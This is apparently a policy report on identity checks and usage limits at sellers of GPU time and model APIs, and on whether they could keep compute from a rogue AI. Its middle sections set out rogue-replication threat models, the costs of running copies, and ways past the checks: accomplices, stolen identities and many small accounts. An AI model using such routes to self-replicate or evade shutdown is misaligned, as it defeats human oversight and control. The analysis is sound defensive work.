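# Identity checks and usage limits for buyers of GPU time and AI model access

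## How computing power and model access are sold, and what the seller can see

Sellers of AI computing power and model access use identity checks to establish who is buying, and usage limits to cap how much one account may consume. They do this mostly to get paid and to keep fraudsters out. Researchers and governments are interested in these controls because large AI models need specialised chips that most users don't own, so whoever rents out the chips or the models can question customers before providing access. How much those questions could achieve depends first on what is for sale and on how much of its use the seller can see.

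### Inference and the two products

A developer trains a model by feeding a very large dataset through it and adjusting its weights, the long list of numbers that determines how the model responds. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Anyone who has the weights file and enough suitable chips can do this, and with more chips they can run more copies at once or run them faster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if a model is capable enough to cause harm, the amount of computing power behind it is a rough guide to how much oversight it needs.

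A buyer can get inference capacity in two ways. With GPU rental, the customer pays by the hour for remote use of accelerator chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), and can run any software on them, including a model it supplies. With a model API, the seller runs the model without giving the customer the weights. The customer's program sends requests over the internet and receives output, and the customer usually pays by the amount of text.

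### What a seller of rented chips can see

Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of companies such as Google Cloud, CoreWeave and Lambda to work out what GPU sellers know about their customers. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Does the seller have it? | Can the buyer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet address, device | Yes | Much of it |
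| Type of chips ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some sellers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code, data and model | Normally no | The question does not arise |

Sellers know most reliably how much computing time a customer bought. A customer who rented 64 chips for 30 days had 46,080 chip-hours available, and no job on those machines can have used more. Sellers know less reliably who the customer is, because a buyer can fake much of the identifying information. They normally know nothing about the content of the work, and they deliberately set up their services that way.

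Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest sellers, distinguishes in its *Data Privacy FAQs* between "account information", such as names, phone numbers and billing details, and "customer content", which covers the customer's software, data and results. AWS promises not to look at the content without the customer's agreement. The exceptions it gives are preventing fraud and abuse and complying with the law. Even when an exception applies, no AWS employee, however senior, has any mechanism for reading the memory or encrypted storage of its current rental machines. Some sellers go further and offer "confidential computing", hardware that makes it technically impossible for them to look in. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a seller can therefore ask customers what they plan to do with the chips but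 will struggle to check the answer.

A seller can partly tell from the outside whether a customer is training a model or running one, because the two leave different traces. A large training run keeps its chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a model that serves outside users has to exchange data with them. Heim and colleagues cite experiments on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, in which software that looked only at such traces told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy. Their caution about this result is justified because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a handful of hardware set-ups, and nobody was trying to hide anything. An error rate of 5% would also produce a lot of false accusations at a company with many customers.

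Heim and colleagues deliberately focus their proposed monitoring on the very largest customers, those with tens of thousands of accelerators, so it would probably miss a few dozen chips running a finished model. Even a seller that correctly recognised a job as inference would not know which model was running. Heim and colleagues therefore rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, but cutting off a particular model as impossible for now unless the seller can inspect the customer's code or data.

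### What a seller of model access can see

The seller of a model API can see much more of what its customers do, because it runs the model and handles every request. By default, OpenAI logs its API customers' prompts, the model's responses, and the results from the automated classifiers that screen them. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

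Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, may be unable to let a supplier store their data, so OpenAI approves certain customers for "zero data retention", under which it does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Automated checks still run on each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that checking requests one at a time can miss misuse that shows up only across many interactions or across several accounts acting together. To address this, OpenAI previewed a system in August 2026 that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company the type and severity of an alert without the text. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer while it investigates a severe risk.

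These arrangements limit what the seller can see, but they probably do little for a buyer trying to hide, because customers must apply and be approved, which means dealing with the company under some name. A more common limit is that many API customers are businesses with users of their own. OpenAI can read what a customer's app sends without knowing which person typed it, and it makes customers with zero retention responsible for their users' conduct.

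### Who sells

A few very large companies dominate cloud computing, the rental of servers and storage. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, put the combined share of AWS, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of a roughly $180 billion market, which includes all rented computing, not just AI chips. Other companies, called "neoclouds", rent out little besides high-end GPUs. The trade publication Verdict names CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Crusoe as the main ones. Marketplaces own few chips and instead list the machines of many small operators, often at the lowest prices available. Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* lists Vast.ai as a marketplace. Dogan, in *Top 70+ Cloud GPU Providers*, counted 71 sellers of GPU time across all three groups in September 2026.

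Buyers can get model access from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from the large clouds, which also sell GPU time, or from companies that host open-weight models. The developers of open-weight models have published the weights for anyone to download. daily.dev's *A practical guide to the 6 categories of AI cloud infrastructure* lists two of these hosts, Fireworks AI and Groq, as dedicated inference platforms. A host can read its customers' requests just as OpenAI can, but a customer it turns away can go to another host of the same model, or download the weights and rent chips.

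Resellers buy capacity from any of these companies and sell it on, sometimes without permission. Authorised sales can also pass through several companies. Verdict notes that neoclouds supply computing power to large companies such as Microsoft and Meta, and a small company hosting an open-weight model may well rent its chips from a neocloud. Each seller deals with its direct customer, so the company that owns the chips may not know who ultimately uses them.

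### Two purchases and four points of control

According to AWS, a buyer who wants to rent its GPUs enters an email address and a password, chooses a personal or business account, and supplies contact details. An identity check is the seller's first chance to intervene, and AWS asks for rather little. Its sign-up page has a step titled "Identity verification", but in most countries the buyer only types in a code that AWS sends to their phone. This proves that the buyer controls the phone number but does not test a claimed identity against evidence such as a passport, which is what this report means by identity verification.

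The buyer must then add a valid payment method and confirm a billing address, so AWS can rely on whatever the bank already knows about the cardholder. The account usually becomes active within minutes, though it can take up to a day.

The new customer still cannot rent a GPU, because of the usage limit. AWS sets quotas for each new account, and according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, an attempt to start a machine beyond the quota fails. For AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of zero for the machine families that carry GPUs. Ordinary machines get a small allowance from the start. The customer has to request an increase, which lets AWS ask questions or refuse before it provides a GPU. Once AWS grants the increase, the customer starts a machine, copies a model onto it and begins inference.

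After that, the seller can only screen the account, which means watching for signs of trouble and closing it if they appear. Sellers of GPU time can see little of the content, so they watch payments, log-in locations and patterns of use.

Buying from a model API is quicker, and a developer can get the first answer within minutes of signing up. The developer typically opens an account with an email address, adds a card or buys credit in advance, and creates an API key, a secret string that the customer's program attaches to every request so the seller knows whom to bill. The same four points of control exist, but the usage limit caps requests per minute or spending per month instead of chips, and screening can cover the text of the requests as well as the account.

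A customer that loses its API account loses the model too, but one that loses its GPU account can start again with any of the other 70 sellers on Dogan's list if it kept a copy of the model's weights.

### Where "know your customer" comes from

The practice of checking customers at sign-up and monitoring them afterwards is called know-your-customer, or KYC, and comes from banking. The Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors from many countries, reviewed a 1999 survey and found serious gaps in some countries' KYC rules and no rules at all in others. In response, its *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001) set minimum standards for banks worldwide and insisted that a bank's duties continue after an account is opened. In the United States, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made identity checks a legal duty, which the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, says applies to all accounts opened from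 1 October 2003.

KYC has three parts. The bank first identifies the customer by asking for their details. The American rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a name, an address, an identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth.

Then the bank checks the answers against independent evidence, such as a passport or driving licence, a company's registration papers, or a credit agency's records. The American rule requires procedures that let the bank form a "reasonable belief", rather than certainty, that it knows who the customer is. The Basel Committee's current international guidance, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), adds that the best documents are the ones hardest to forge or obtain illicitly. If the customer is a company, the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns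 or controls it.

Finally, the bank monitors the customer, learning what is normal for them and looking into departures from it. The global standard, in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, forbids anonymous accounts and requires a bank that cannot complete its checks to refuse the customer or end the relationship.

Banking rules also tie identity checks to the amount of money involved. Recommendation 10 sets a threshold of 15,000 dollars or euros for checks on one-off transactions, and counts smaller payments together if they appear linked. Where the risk is low, it lets a bank delay verifying a customer until the account's activity passes a set amount. A GPU seller that lets new customers rent little or nothing until it has vetted them follows much the same logic. Computing customers can get around such limits by splitting their usage across accounts, as bank customers do when they split their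 money into smaller sums to avoid a threshold.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed extending KYC to cloud companies. The first two parts of KYC are fairly easy to apply to them, but monitoring is harder. A bank sees every payment its customer makes, and those payments are what it is concerned about. A model API seller has comparable records in its logs, but a GPU seller sees only how much computing time its customer uses.

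### Three buyers

Three imaginary buyers will serve as test cases for everything that follows.

Some buyers want to stay anonymous, though often no rule forbids selling to them. They may be planning a crime, or they may just dislike sending a passport scan to a software company, and the seller cannot tell which at sign-up.

Another is a company that the law or the seller's terms bar from buying, perhaps because of the country it operates from or the people who own it. It has money, staff and genuine registration papers, so it will pass a check that only confirms the customer is a real business. To stop it, the seller has to find the fact that disqualifies it, and the company has a strong reason to order under another firm's name.

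The last is a rogue model, an AI model running outside its developer's control and pursuing goals nobody authorised. It has no passport or face of its own to present for an identity check, so any identity it uses belongs to somebody else. What it needs to buy depends on whether it has a copy of its own weights. If it does, it can run more copies of itself on rented GPUs, and the seller will see an account, a payment and chips in use, but not which model is running on them. If it doesn't, it can run more copies of itself only through somebody who has the weights and is already running them. It then has to buy access from a model API, whose seller knows which model is answering and can usually read the requests. It could still rent GPUs and run an open-weight model on them, but that would give it a different model as an assistant, not another copy of itself.

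## The argument that checks on buyers could keep computing power from a rogue model

A rogue model can act only while it is running on somebody's chips, and most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that can refuse a customer. Sellers might therefore be able to contain a rogue model by checking who buys from them. The argument has five premises:

1. A rogue model needs more inference capacity than it already holds.
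2. It must get that capacity from sellers that check their buyers.
3. It cannot pass the checks.
4. What it can get without passing them is small, and it cannot add up many small amounts.
5. Nobody who does pass the checks will supply it.

The checks keep computing power from a rogue model if all five premises are true, but they may fail if even one is false. For example, a model that fails every identity check can still buy from a seller that doesn't check, or through a customer who passed. The premises can also be true only for large amounts of computing power. A rogue model might be unable to get 10,000 chips but easily get 16, so the strength of the argument depends on how many chips are enough to worry about.

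### What would refute each premise

A rogue model would not need to buy computing power if it could do serious harm with the chips it started on, or if it could use chips without buying access to them, such as those of the company that trained it.

The argument assumes that a rogue model must buy computing power from sellers that check their buyers, which would be false if enough chips were available elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This helps the argument, because it is easier to hold five large companies to a rule than dozens of small ones. But the rest is harder to monitor. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total, so more than half is elsewhere. Barnett (2026) warns in *The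 Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a large enough number of untracked chips could defeat government controls even if most chips remained easy to track.

Researchers can test whether a model can pass the checks by giving it a sign-up form and seeing how far it gets. The premise that a model can't pass them would be refuted if the model forged a passport or paid somebody to show their face to the camera. The premise about small amounts would fail if one buyer could run hundreds of small accounts without any seller noticing that they were connected.

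The premise that nobody will supply a rogue model is the most demanding, since it has to hold for everyone who has passed the checks. One large reseller that didn't check its own customers would make it false, as would a steady supply of stolen accounts. Sellers also have a conflict of interest that may lead them to ignore suspicious customers, since reporting a customer means losing that customer's money. The "Rogue Replication Timeline", a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*, describes a cloud company that works out that a powerful AI is renting its machines. Instead of reporting the AI, someone at the company copies its weights and sells access to them. Governments later order very thorough KYC, which cloud companies oppose because rogue AIs have become good customers. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of what real sellers would do.

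### METR's threat model

Much of the thinking about how a rogue model would get chips comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2023, when it was also known as ARC Evals, METR introduced the idea of "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which an AI agent acquires resources, copies itself and copes with obstacles. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that METR's list of steps included making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. The framework explicitly did not require a model to be able to steal its own weights. Wijk, who works on threat modelling at METR, made a rough attempt to define when this ability would become dangerous.

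In METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model, as Barnett outlines it, a model might acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also draws on METR, adds the evolutionary argument that copies better at earning money and avoiding detection would crowd out the others. It judged that models were not yet capable of all this, because GPT-5 could finish software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half of the time, and replication was thought to require the ability to do tasks lasting weeks. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so that gap is weak evidence about current models.

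A rogue model would turn money into copies of itself by renting chips. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a 2024 post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, focuses on whether a model can earn more than its chips cost to rent. If a GPU costs a dollar an hour, a model that can reliably earn more than that by running on it can pay for its own upkeep and put the surplus towards another GPU. The number of copies would then grow exponentially, though the post predicts that this growth would level off at some point.

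METR has since studied a case in which a rogue model wouldn't have to buy computing power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the motive and the ability to launch a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would operate on their own without people knowing. Such agents could run on their developer's chips, so checks on buyers would never apply to them. This is the clearest exception to the premise that a rogue model needs more capacity than it holds. It is serious because the leading developers have access to enormous numbers of chips, although the word "minimal" suggests that such a deployment would start small.

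An organisation that deploys a rogue model can do little once copies have spread beyond its control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats rogue replication as being at the limit of what it can address, because no single party has the authority to shut down every copy. Companies that rent out the chips would be among the few still able to act.

### How many chips, and at what price

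A model that has left its developer may need more capacity, depending on how many copies it has to run. An "instance" here is a copy working through one task. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around 1,000 GB, and they have to fit into the chips' memory. Nvidia's B200, a recent high-end chip, has 192 GB of memory (gpu-cost.pages.dev, *NVIDIA B200 rental price per hour*, 2026). A server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB, which leaves about 536 GB once the weights are loaded.

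All the instances on a server can share one copy of the weights, but each needs separate memory for the text it is working on. Suppose that each needs 10 GB for this, so about 50 fit on a server, that the chips can serve all 50 at a useful speed, and that the instances work around the clock. The median on-demand price of a B200 was $7.99 an hour in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. At that price a server costs $63.92 an hour, or about $1.28 per instance.

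| Parallel instances | Eight-GPU servers | B200 chips | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 16 | $128 | $1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 20 | 160 | $1,278 | $11.2 million |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,600 | $12,784 | $112 million |

The 10 GB figure is the least certain of these assumptions, because the memory an instance needs depends on the model's design and on how much text it is working with. If each instance needed 50 GB, only ten would fit on a server, and running 10,000 instances would cost about $64,000 an hour. At 2.5 GB each, 200 would fit, and the cost would drop to about $3,200 an hour, provided the chips could run that many fast enough.

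Prices also vary a lot between sellers. The cheapest on-demand B200 on gpu-cost.pages.dev in June 2026 cost $3.50 an hour, less than half of the November median. Sarı estimates that buyers can also save about 46% on the newest chips by accepting "spot" capacity, which the seller can interrupt. Older chips would not save a rogue model much. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, so this model would need two such servers. At median prices, the pair costs about as much as one B200 server but has room for only about half as many instances.

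The biggest sellers are among the most expensive. A server with eight H100s costs $55.04 an hour at AWS and $88.49 at Google Cloud, according to *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026), while Sarı's median works out at about $31. A rogue model with limited money would therefore tend to rent from smaller sellers, whatever checks the big ones had.

Even the largest of these purchases is tiny next to the world's supply of AI chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total at over 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures each chip's performance relative to an H100 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). If one B200 counts as two and a half H100s, then 10,000 instances need 4,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.03% of the total. The share is now smaller because the stock has kept growing, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each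 quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The 29% of computing power that the five largest owners did not hold was about a thousand times what these 10,000 instances need.

Most of those chips are not available to a new customer. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In early November Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings. Buyers can reserve capacity instead, but for terms of three months or more they typically have to pay about 25% in advance. Three months of 200 servers would cost about $28 million at the on-demand price, so the deposit could be as much as $7 million. A shortage like this holds back a rogue model even if nobody checks its identity, but only while the shortage lasts.

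The size of the order probably wouldn't reveal a rogue model either. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Large sellers are therefore used to far bigger customers.

Inference is also easy for a rogue model to split up. Each server can work without the others, so 200 servers could come from 200 different sellers. The smallest useful purchase is a single machine, which costs about $64 an hour, or $560,000 a year. Heim and colleagues would aim their monitoring at customers with tens of thousands of accelerators, far more than the 1,600 that 10,000 instances need. To stop a rogue model from running at all, sellers would have to check every customer that rents even one machine.

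A person helping the model could also buy the hardware. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites an estimate of $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight B200s. At the median rental price, renting one would cost more than buying it after nine to eleven months. The helper would need space and enough electricity for the server, but no seller of GPU time would be involved.

Barnett says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. At the median price, 10,000 B200s would cost $79,900 an hour, or about $173 million for 90 days. The chips normally have to be close together with fast connections between them, although researchers are getting better at training across scattered sites. A rogue model trying to train its own successor would therefore probably have to deal with one of the few sellers that can supply a cluster of that size.

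The premise that a rogue model needs more computing power is strong if the model is trying to compete with the leading developers, and fairly strong if it is trying to commit fraud on a very large scale. The premise is weak if the model is only trying to keep running, because a single server is enough for that, and the model may have one from the start.

### Agents that do not hold their weights

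These sums apply to a model that already has its weights and needs to rent GPUs. Open weights are free to download, but a rogue frontier model would first have to steal or recreate its own weights and might then need much more hardware, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out.

An agent that buys access to a hosted model can copy itself much more easily. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, describes agents that consist of a few text files, about 50 KB in total, containing a character description and instructions for a hosted model. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became very popular in early 2026, runs agents in this way. To make a copy, the agent puts the files on another server and starts the program there. The server can be very basic, and free hosting may be enough, because the model runs on somebody else's chips.

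Such an agent is also easier to cut off. It has no inference capacity of its own, so it always needs a seller. The hosting company can shut down its server, the model's seller can refuse its requests, and a payment company can close its account. *Personality self-replicators* recommends that all three prepare for this. Hosting companies could look for servers that make frequent calls to model sellers, and financial companies could consider stricter KYC for customers that appear to be agents.

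The main weakness of this plan is that the agent can switch to another model. The post argued that only the most sophisticated models could keep such an agent going for long, which put a few sellers in a strong position to stop it, but it predicted that open-weight models would catch up. Once they do, an agent that one seller turns away can go to another, or run an open-weight model on a rented GPU server and become as hard to cut off as a model that escaped with its weights. The post predicts that these agents will cause harm more like that of computer viruses than an existential catastrophe.

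### Denial, delay, higher cost and a trace

A check can be useful even if a rogue model eventually gets past it. Suppose every seller demanded a passport and a live photograph before renting out an eight-GPU server. A rogue model might find no way to meet this demand and be denied the server. Or it might find somebody willing to sign up on its behalf after a delay of three weeks. It would probably have to pay that person, so each server would cost it more. The seller would also have a real passport on file, leaving a trace for investigators. Of these four effects, only denial requires all five premises to be true.

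Higher costs can also slow a rogue model's growth. Suppose the model spends everything it earns each month on renting instances for the next month. If an instance earns *r* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour, the number of instances is multiplied by *r*/*c* every month. If an instance earned $2.56 and cost $1.28, the number would double monthly and grow from 100 to 10,000 in under seven months. If checks raised the cost by half, to $1.92, the same growth would take 16 months.

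An instance that earned only 10% more than its original cost would lose money after that increase, and the population would shrink. Raising the cost therefore works best against a rogue model that barely covers its costs. It would do little against one that made large profits from fraud, although that model would still have to find enough victims, enough chips to rent and a way around the sellers' usage limits.

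The records left by identity checks don't slow a rogue model down until somebody follows them up. Because a GPU seller normally can't see which model a customer is running, investigators would have to start from something else, such as a payment from a fraud victim, and work back to the account. A court can imprison a person who lent the model a passport, and that risk may deter some helpers. If the model used a stolen identity, the passport would lead investigators to an innocent person, though payment records and log-in addresses might still connect the account to others.

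### Whether delay is worth having

AI models are improving so quickly that people disagree about how much delaying a rogue model would achieve. A commenter replying to *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* argued that a rogue model would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models to stay relevant, with far fewer chips and with people constantly trying to shut it down. On this view, delay would achieve a lot, because each month that checks held the model back would leave it further behind, and the people trying to shut it down could use newer models.

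The commenter added that a rogue model spending large sums would also have to fool the police and everyone else who might notice. The *AI 2027* spin-off imagines about a million rogue instances by April 2027. On the same assumptions as in the table, these would need 160,000 B200s and cost about $11 billion a year. It would be very hard to earn and spend that much without attracting attention.

The opposing view is that a delay would achieve little, because the same abilities will soon need fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If the number of chips needed to run a model of a given ability fell just as fast, a job that takes 1,600 chips today would take about 530 in a year at the slow rate and 27 at the fast one. A check that applied only to large orders would soon miss it. This projection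 is probably too pessimistic, since the estimates are mainly about training, and the computing power needed to run models may fall more slowly. And a rogue model would benefit only if it could switch to a more efficient model or make itself more efficient.

Both views can be right, because a rogue model can become more dangerous while falling further behind the leading developers. The risk that it will help somebody make a weapon depends on what the model can do, and a delay reduces that risk only if people use the time to prepare. If the concern is that it will overpower defenders who have their own AI, how it compares with their AI matters more, and a delay helps as long as their AI keeps improving.

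A pause in AI development would weaken the case for delay, because the leading developers would stop improving their models while the rogue model might keep improving. Governments that could enforce a pause might also be able to keep most chips away from a rogue model. But Barnett argues that restraining inference is much harder than restraining training, because a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor.

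The value of delay also depends on whether the rogue model needs rented chips to improve. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several fictional accounts of AIs escaping. In one, AI needs huge amounts of computing power to improve, which the post gives as the probable reason the escaped AIs have little impact. In another, an escaped AI uses a cryptocurrency scheme to get past KYC checks, then takes over a billion devices and improves very quickly. In a third, the AI keeps improving mainly inside the company that built it, where checks on buyers would not delay it.

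## Verifying a person: the identity checks used by sellers of model access

Whether a rogue model can pass a seller's checks depends on what the seller asks for. Almost any buyer can supply an email address and a phone number. OpenAI and Anthropic now also ask some customers for a passport or similar document and a live photograph of their face, which are much harder for a rogue model to supply because it has no identity document or face. Both companies have used the same outside firm, Persona Identities, to run these document and face checks.

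### How a remote identity check works

A full check has about six steps:

1. The customer photographs a government-issued document, such as a passport or driving licence.
2. Software tests whether the document looks genuine. It checks the layout and security features, the expiry date, and whether the printed details agree with each other.
3. The customer takes a live selfie. Software looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera and not a photograph or a synthetic video, a test called liveness detection.
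4. Software turns the face in the selfie and the face on the document into lists of numbers, called templates, and calculates how similar they are.
5. The verification firm compares the name, date of birth and document number with other records, such as official databases or details the customer gave earlier.
6. The firm or the seller passes the customer, fails them or asks them to try again.

The order of these checks varies, and some customers go through only some of them. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* asks for a selfie only "if requested", and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says only that customers may have to take one. A customer who doesn't take a selfie has shown that they have an identity document, but not that it belongs to them.

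Both companies require the original physical document and refuse scans, screenshots and photocopies. Most modern passports contain a chip with data digitally signed by the issuing government, and this data is far harder to fake than a printed page. Neither company mentions the chip on its help page.

Even a full check shows only that, at one moment, somebody presented a document that looked genuine and a face that looked live and resembled the photograph on it, which is usually less than the seller wants to know.

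| What the seller wants to know | What tests it | How it can be false after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The identity is real | Document test, database comparison | The forgery was good enough |
| The person at the camera is its owner | Live selfie, face match | The software accepted a lookalike or a synthetic video |
| That person is the one using the account | Nothing | They gave or sold the account to somebody else |
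| That person is allowed to buy | Only what the document happens to show | Their employer or a second nationality disqualifies them |

The selfie is meant to catch someone using a stolen passport. An accomplice who shows their own passport and then hands over the password will pass every step, because the check ends before anyone else uses the account. A market for this may already exist. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), relying on a Telegram channel, describes people in Russia selling verification of Claude accounts with other people's documents.

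### How often the checks are wrong

Face-matching software can make two kinds of error. A false match accepts a stranger as the owner of the document, and a false non-match rejects the real owner. The software produces a similarity score, and someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a pass. Raising it lets fewer strangers through but turns away more genuine customers, so a vendor that advertises only one of the two error rates tells customers very little. Document tests and liveness tests involve the same trade-off.

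Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page gives an error rate for any step or the share of customers who fail. A hypothetical example shows why these figures matter. Suppose a check stops 95% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of honest customers. If 1,000 of a seller's 100,000 customers are impostors, the check stops 950 of them and lets 50 through. It also rejects 1,980 honest customers, who make up about two-thirds of everyone it turns away.

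If the seller instead checks only accounts that already look suspicious, and 20,000 of the 100,000 belong to impostors, fewer than 8% of the rejections are mistakes. That is a good reason to check selectively, although 1,000 impostors still get through.

Allowing more attempts also gives a forged document a better chance of passing. If it had a 10% chance each time, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a verification firm can recognize a document it has already rejected, but a rogue model trying to get one account needs to succeed only once. Allowing only one attempt, however, would be harsh on honest customers, many of whom fail because of a blurry photo.

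Average error rates would probably overstate how well the checks work against a capable attacker. Most people who take the checks are cooperative customers or ordinary fraudsters, whereas a capable attacker can look for whichever weakness is easiest to exploit.

### OpenAI's organisation checks

OpenAI began offering "Verified Organization" status to API customers in April 2025. It explained that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, and that it wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else (quoted in Tech Edition, *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models*, 2025).

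The check controls access to particular models, so a customer who skips it can still buy access to others. One developer discussing the launch in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that API customers in the lower three of OpenAI's five paid usage tiers needed verification to use two new models, o3 and o4-mini. Customers in the top two tiers could use both models without verification but missed out on some features. OpenAI soon required the same check for its new image model.

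According to Singh (2025), OpenAI also let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations would not qualify at all. One passport could therefore verify about four organisations a year, and a buyer who wanted 100 verified organisations within 90 days would need 100 documents. This limit is probably the check's most useful feature against a buyer who wants large capacity through many accounts. Even if the check can be beaten, each further account requires another document and, if OpenAI asks for a selfie, another face.

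The rule also blocked people it was not aimed at. In another forum thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a developer had verified a personal account and then could not verify the business account that needed the new models. The developer was told to try another ID or wait 90 days. That left a gap in the rule, because a person with both a passport and a driving licence had two chances to verify.

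OpenAI has since changed the wording so that the limit applies to each person. An individual can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block the access of anyone who tries to verify several. This is stricter, but enforcing it presumably requires somebody to keep enough information to recognise the same person later, even if they use a different document.

By July 2026 OpenAI had added separate business checks, according to a copy of its *API Organization Verification* from that month. A business may have to give its registered name and address, a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the person applying has authority to do so. OpenAI may compare these with official records, and it expects accurate information about what the business does or how it plans to use the models. Some products require the business check, some the identity check, and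 some both. Neither check necessarily establishes who owns the company.

A customer who fails the check keeps whatever access they had before. An anonymous buyer must then do without the newest models or go to a seller that doesn't check identity. Failing could matter more to a rogue model that has no copy of its own weights, because the one model it needs may require the check.

### Anthropic's checks on flagged accounts

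Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. A spokesperson quoted by Business Today (2026) said the checks applied to a small number of cases where the company saw signs of fraud or abuse. In June another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, described the checks as a way for users with flagged accounts to appeal instead of being banned outright, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

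Anthropic may require identity checks in more cases than these statements suggest. It says on its help page that users may also have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". It hasn't said how many users it has asked to do so.

Anthropic's new privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, describes the data it may collect for these checks. The policy covers only Free, Pro and Max accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Team and Enterprise customers, and developers who buy API access, come under separate terms but aren't exempt from checks. By November the help page also covered organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address, a registration number and the ID of the person acting for them. Commercial accounts probably matter more for large inference capacity, because software that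 sends bulk requests normally uses the API.

OpenAI checks a customer's identity before allowing them to use a restricted model. Anthropic usually checks after something about an account has attracted attention, so its check can work only as well as the screening before it. A rogue model that behaved like an ordinary paying customer might never be asked for a passport. But selective checking spares most honest users from having to prove their identity.

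### Access by application

Sellers limit a few models to selected customers, so passing an identity check is not enough to get access. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. When it announced Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic began letting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for access.

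OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers in June 2026, after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI warns verified customers that some programmes require a separate review, and that an organisation may have to assign access to approved users by name.

In a review like this, the seller can ask why the customer wants the model and check whether the customer's work is consistent with the answer. A forged passport and a convincing selfie would not give a rogue model a history as a security company or a hospital laboratory. It would do better to take over an account inside an approved organisation, so it is sensible to name the individual users as well. These reviews take a lot of labour, so a seller can study hundreds of applicants closely, but not the millions of people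 who use its ordinary models.

### Customers who come through another company

Anthropic also sells its models through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, where customers have accounts with the cloud company. Anthropic's help page describes prompts that appear to Claude users but does not mention these customers, so they may face only the cloud company's own checks, such as AWS's phone code and payment card. However, a cloud company can ask for more before it provides a particular model.

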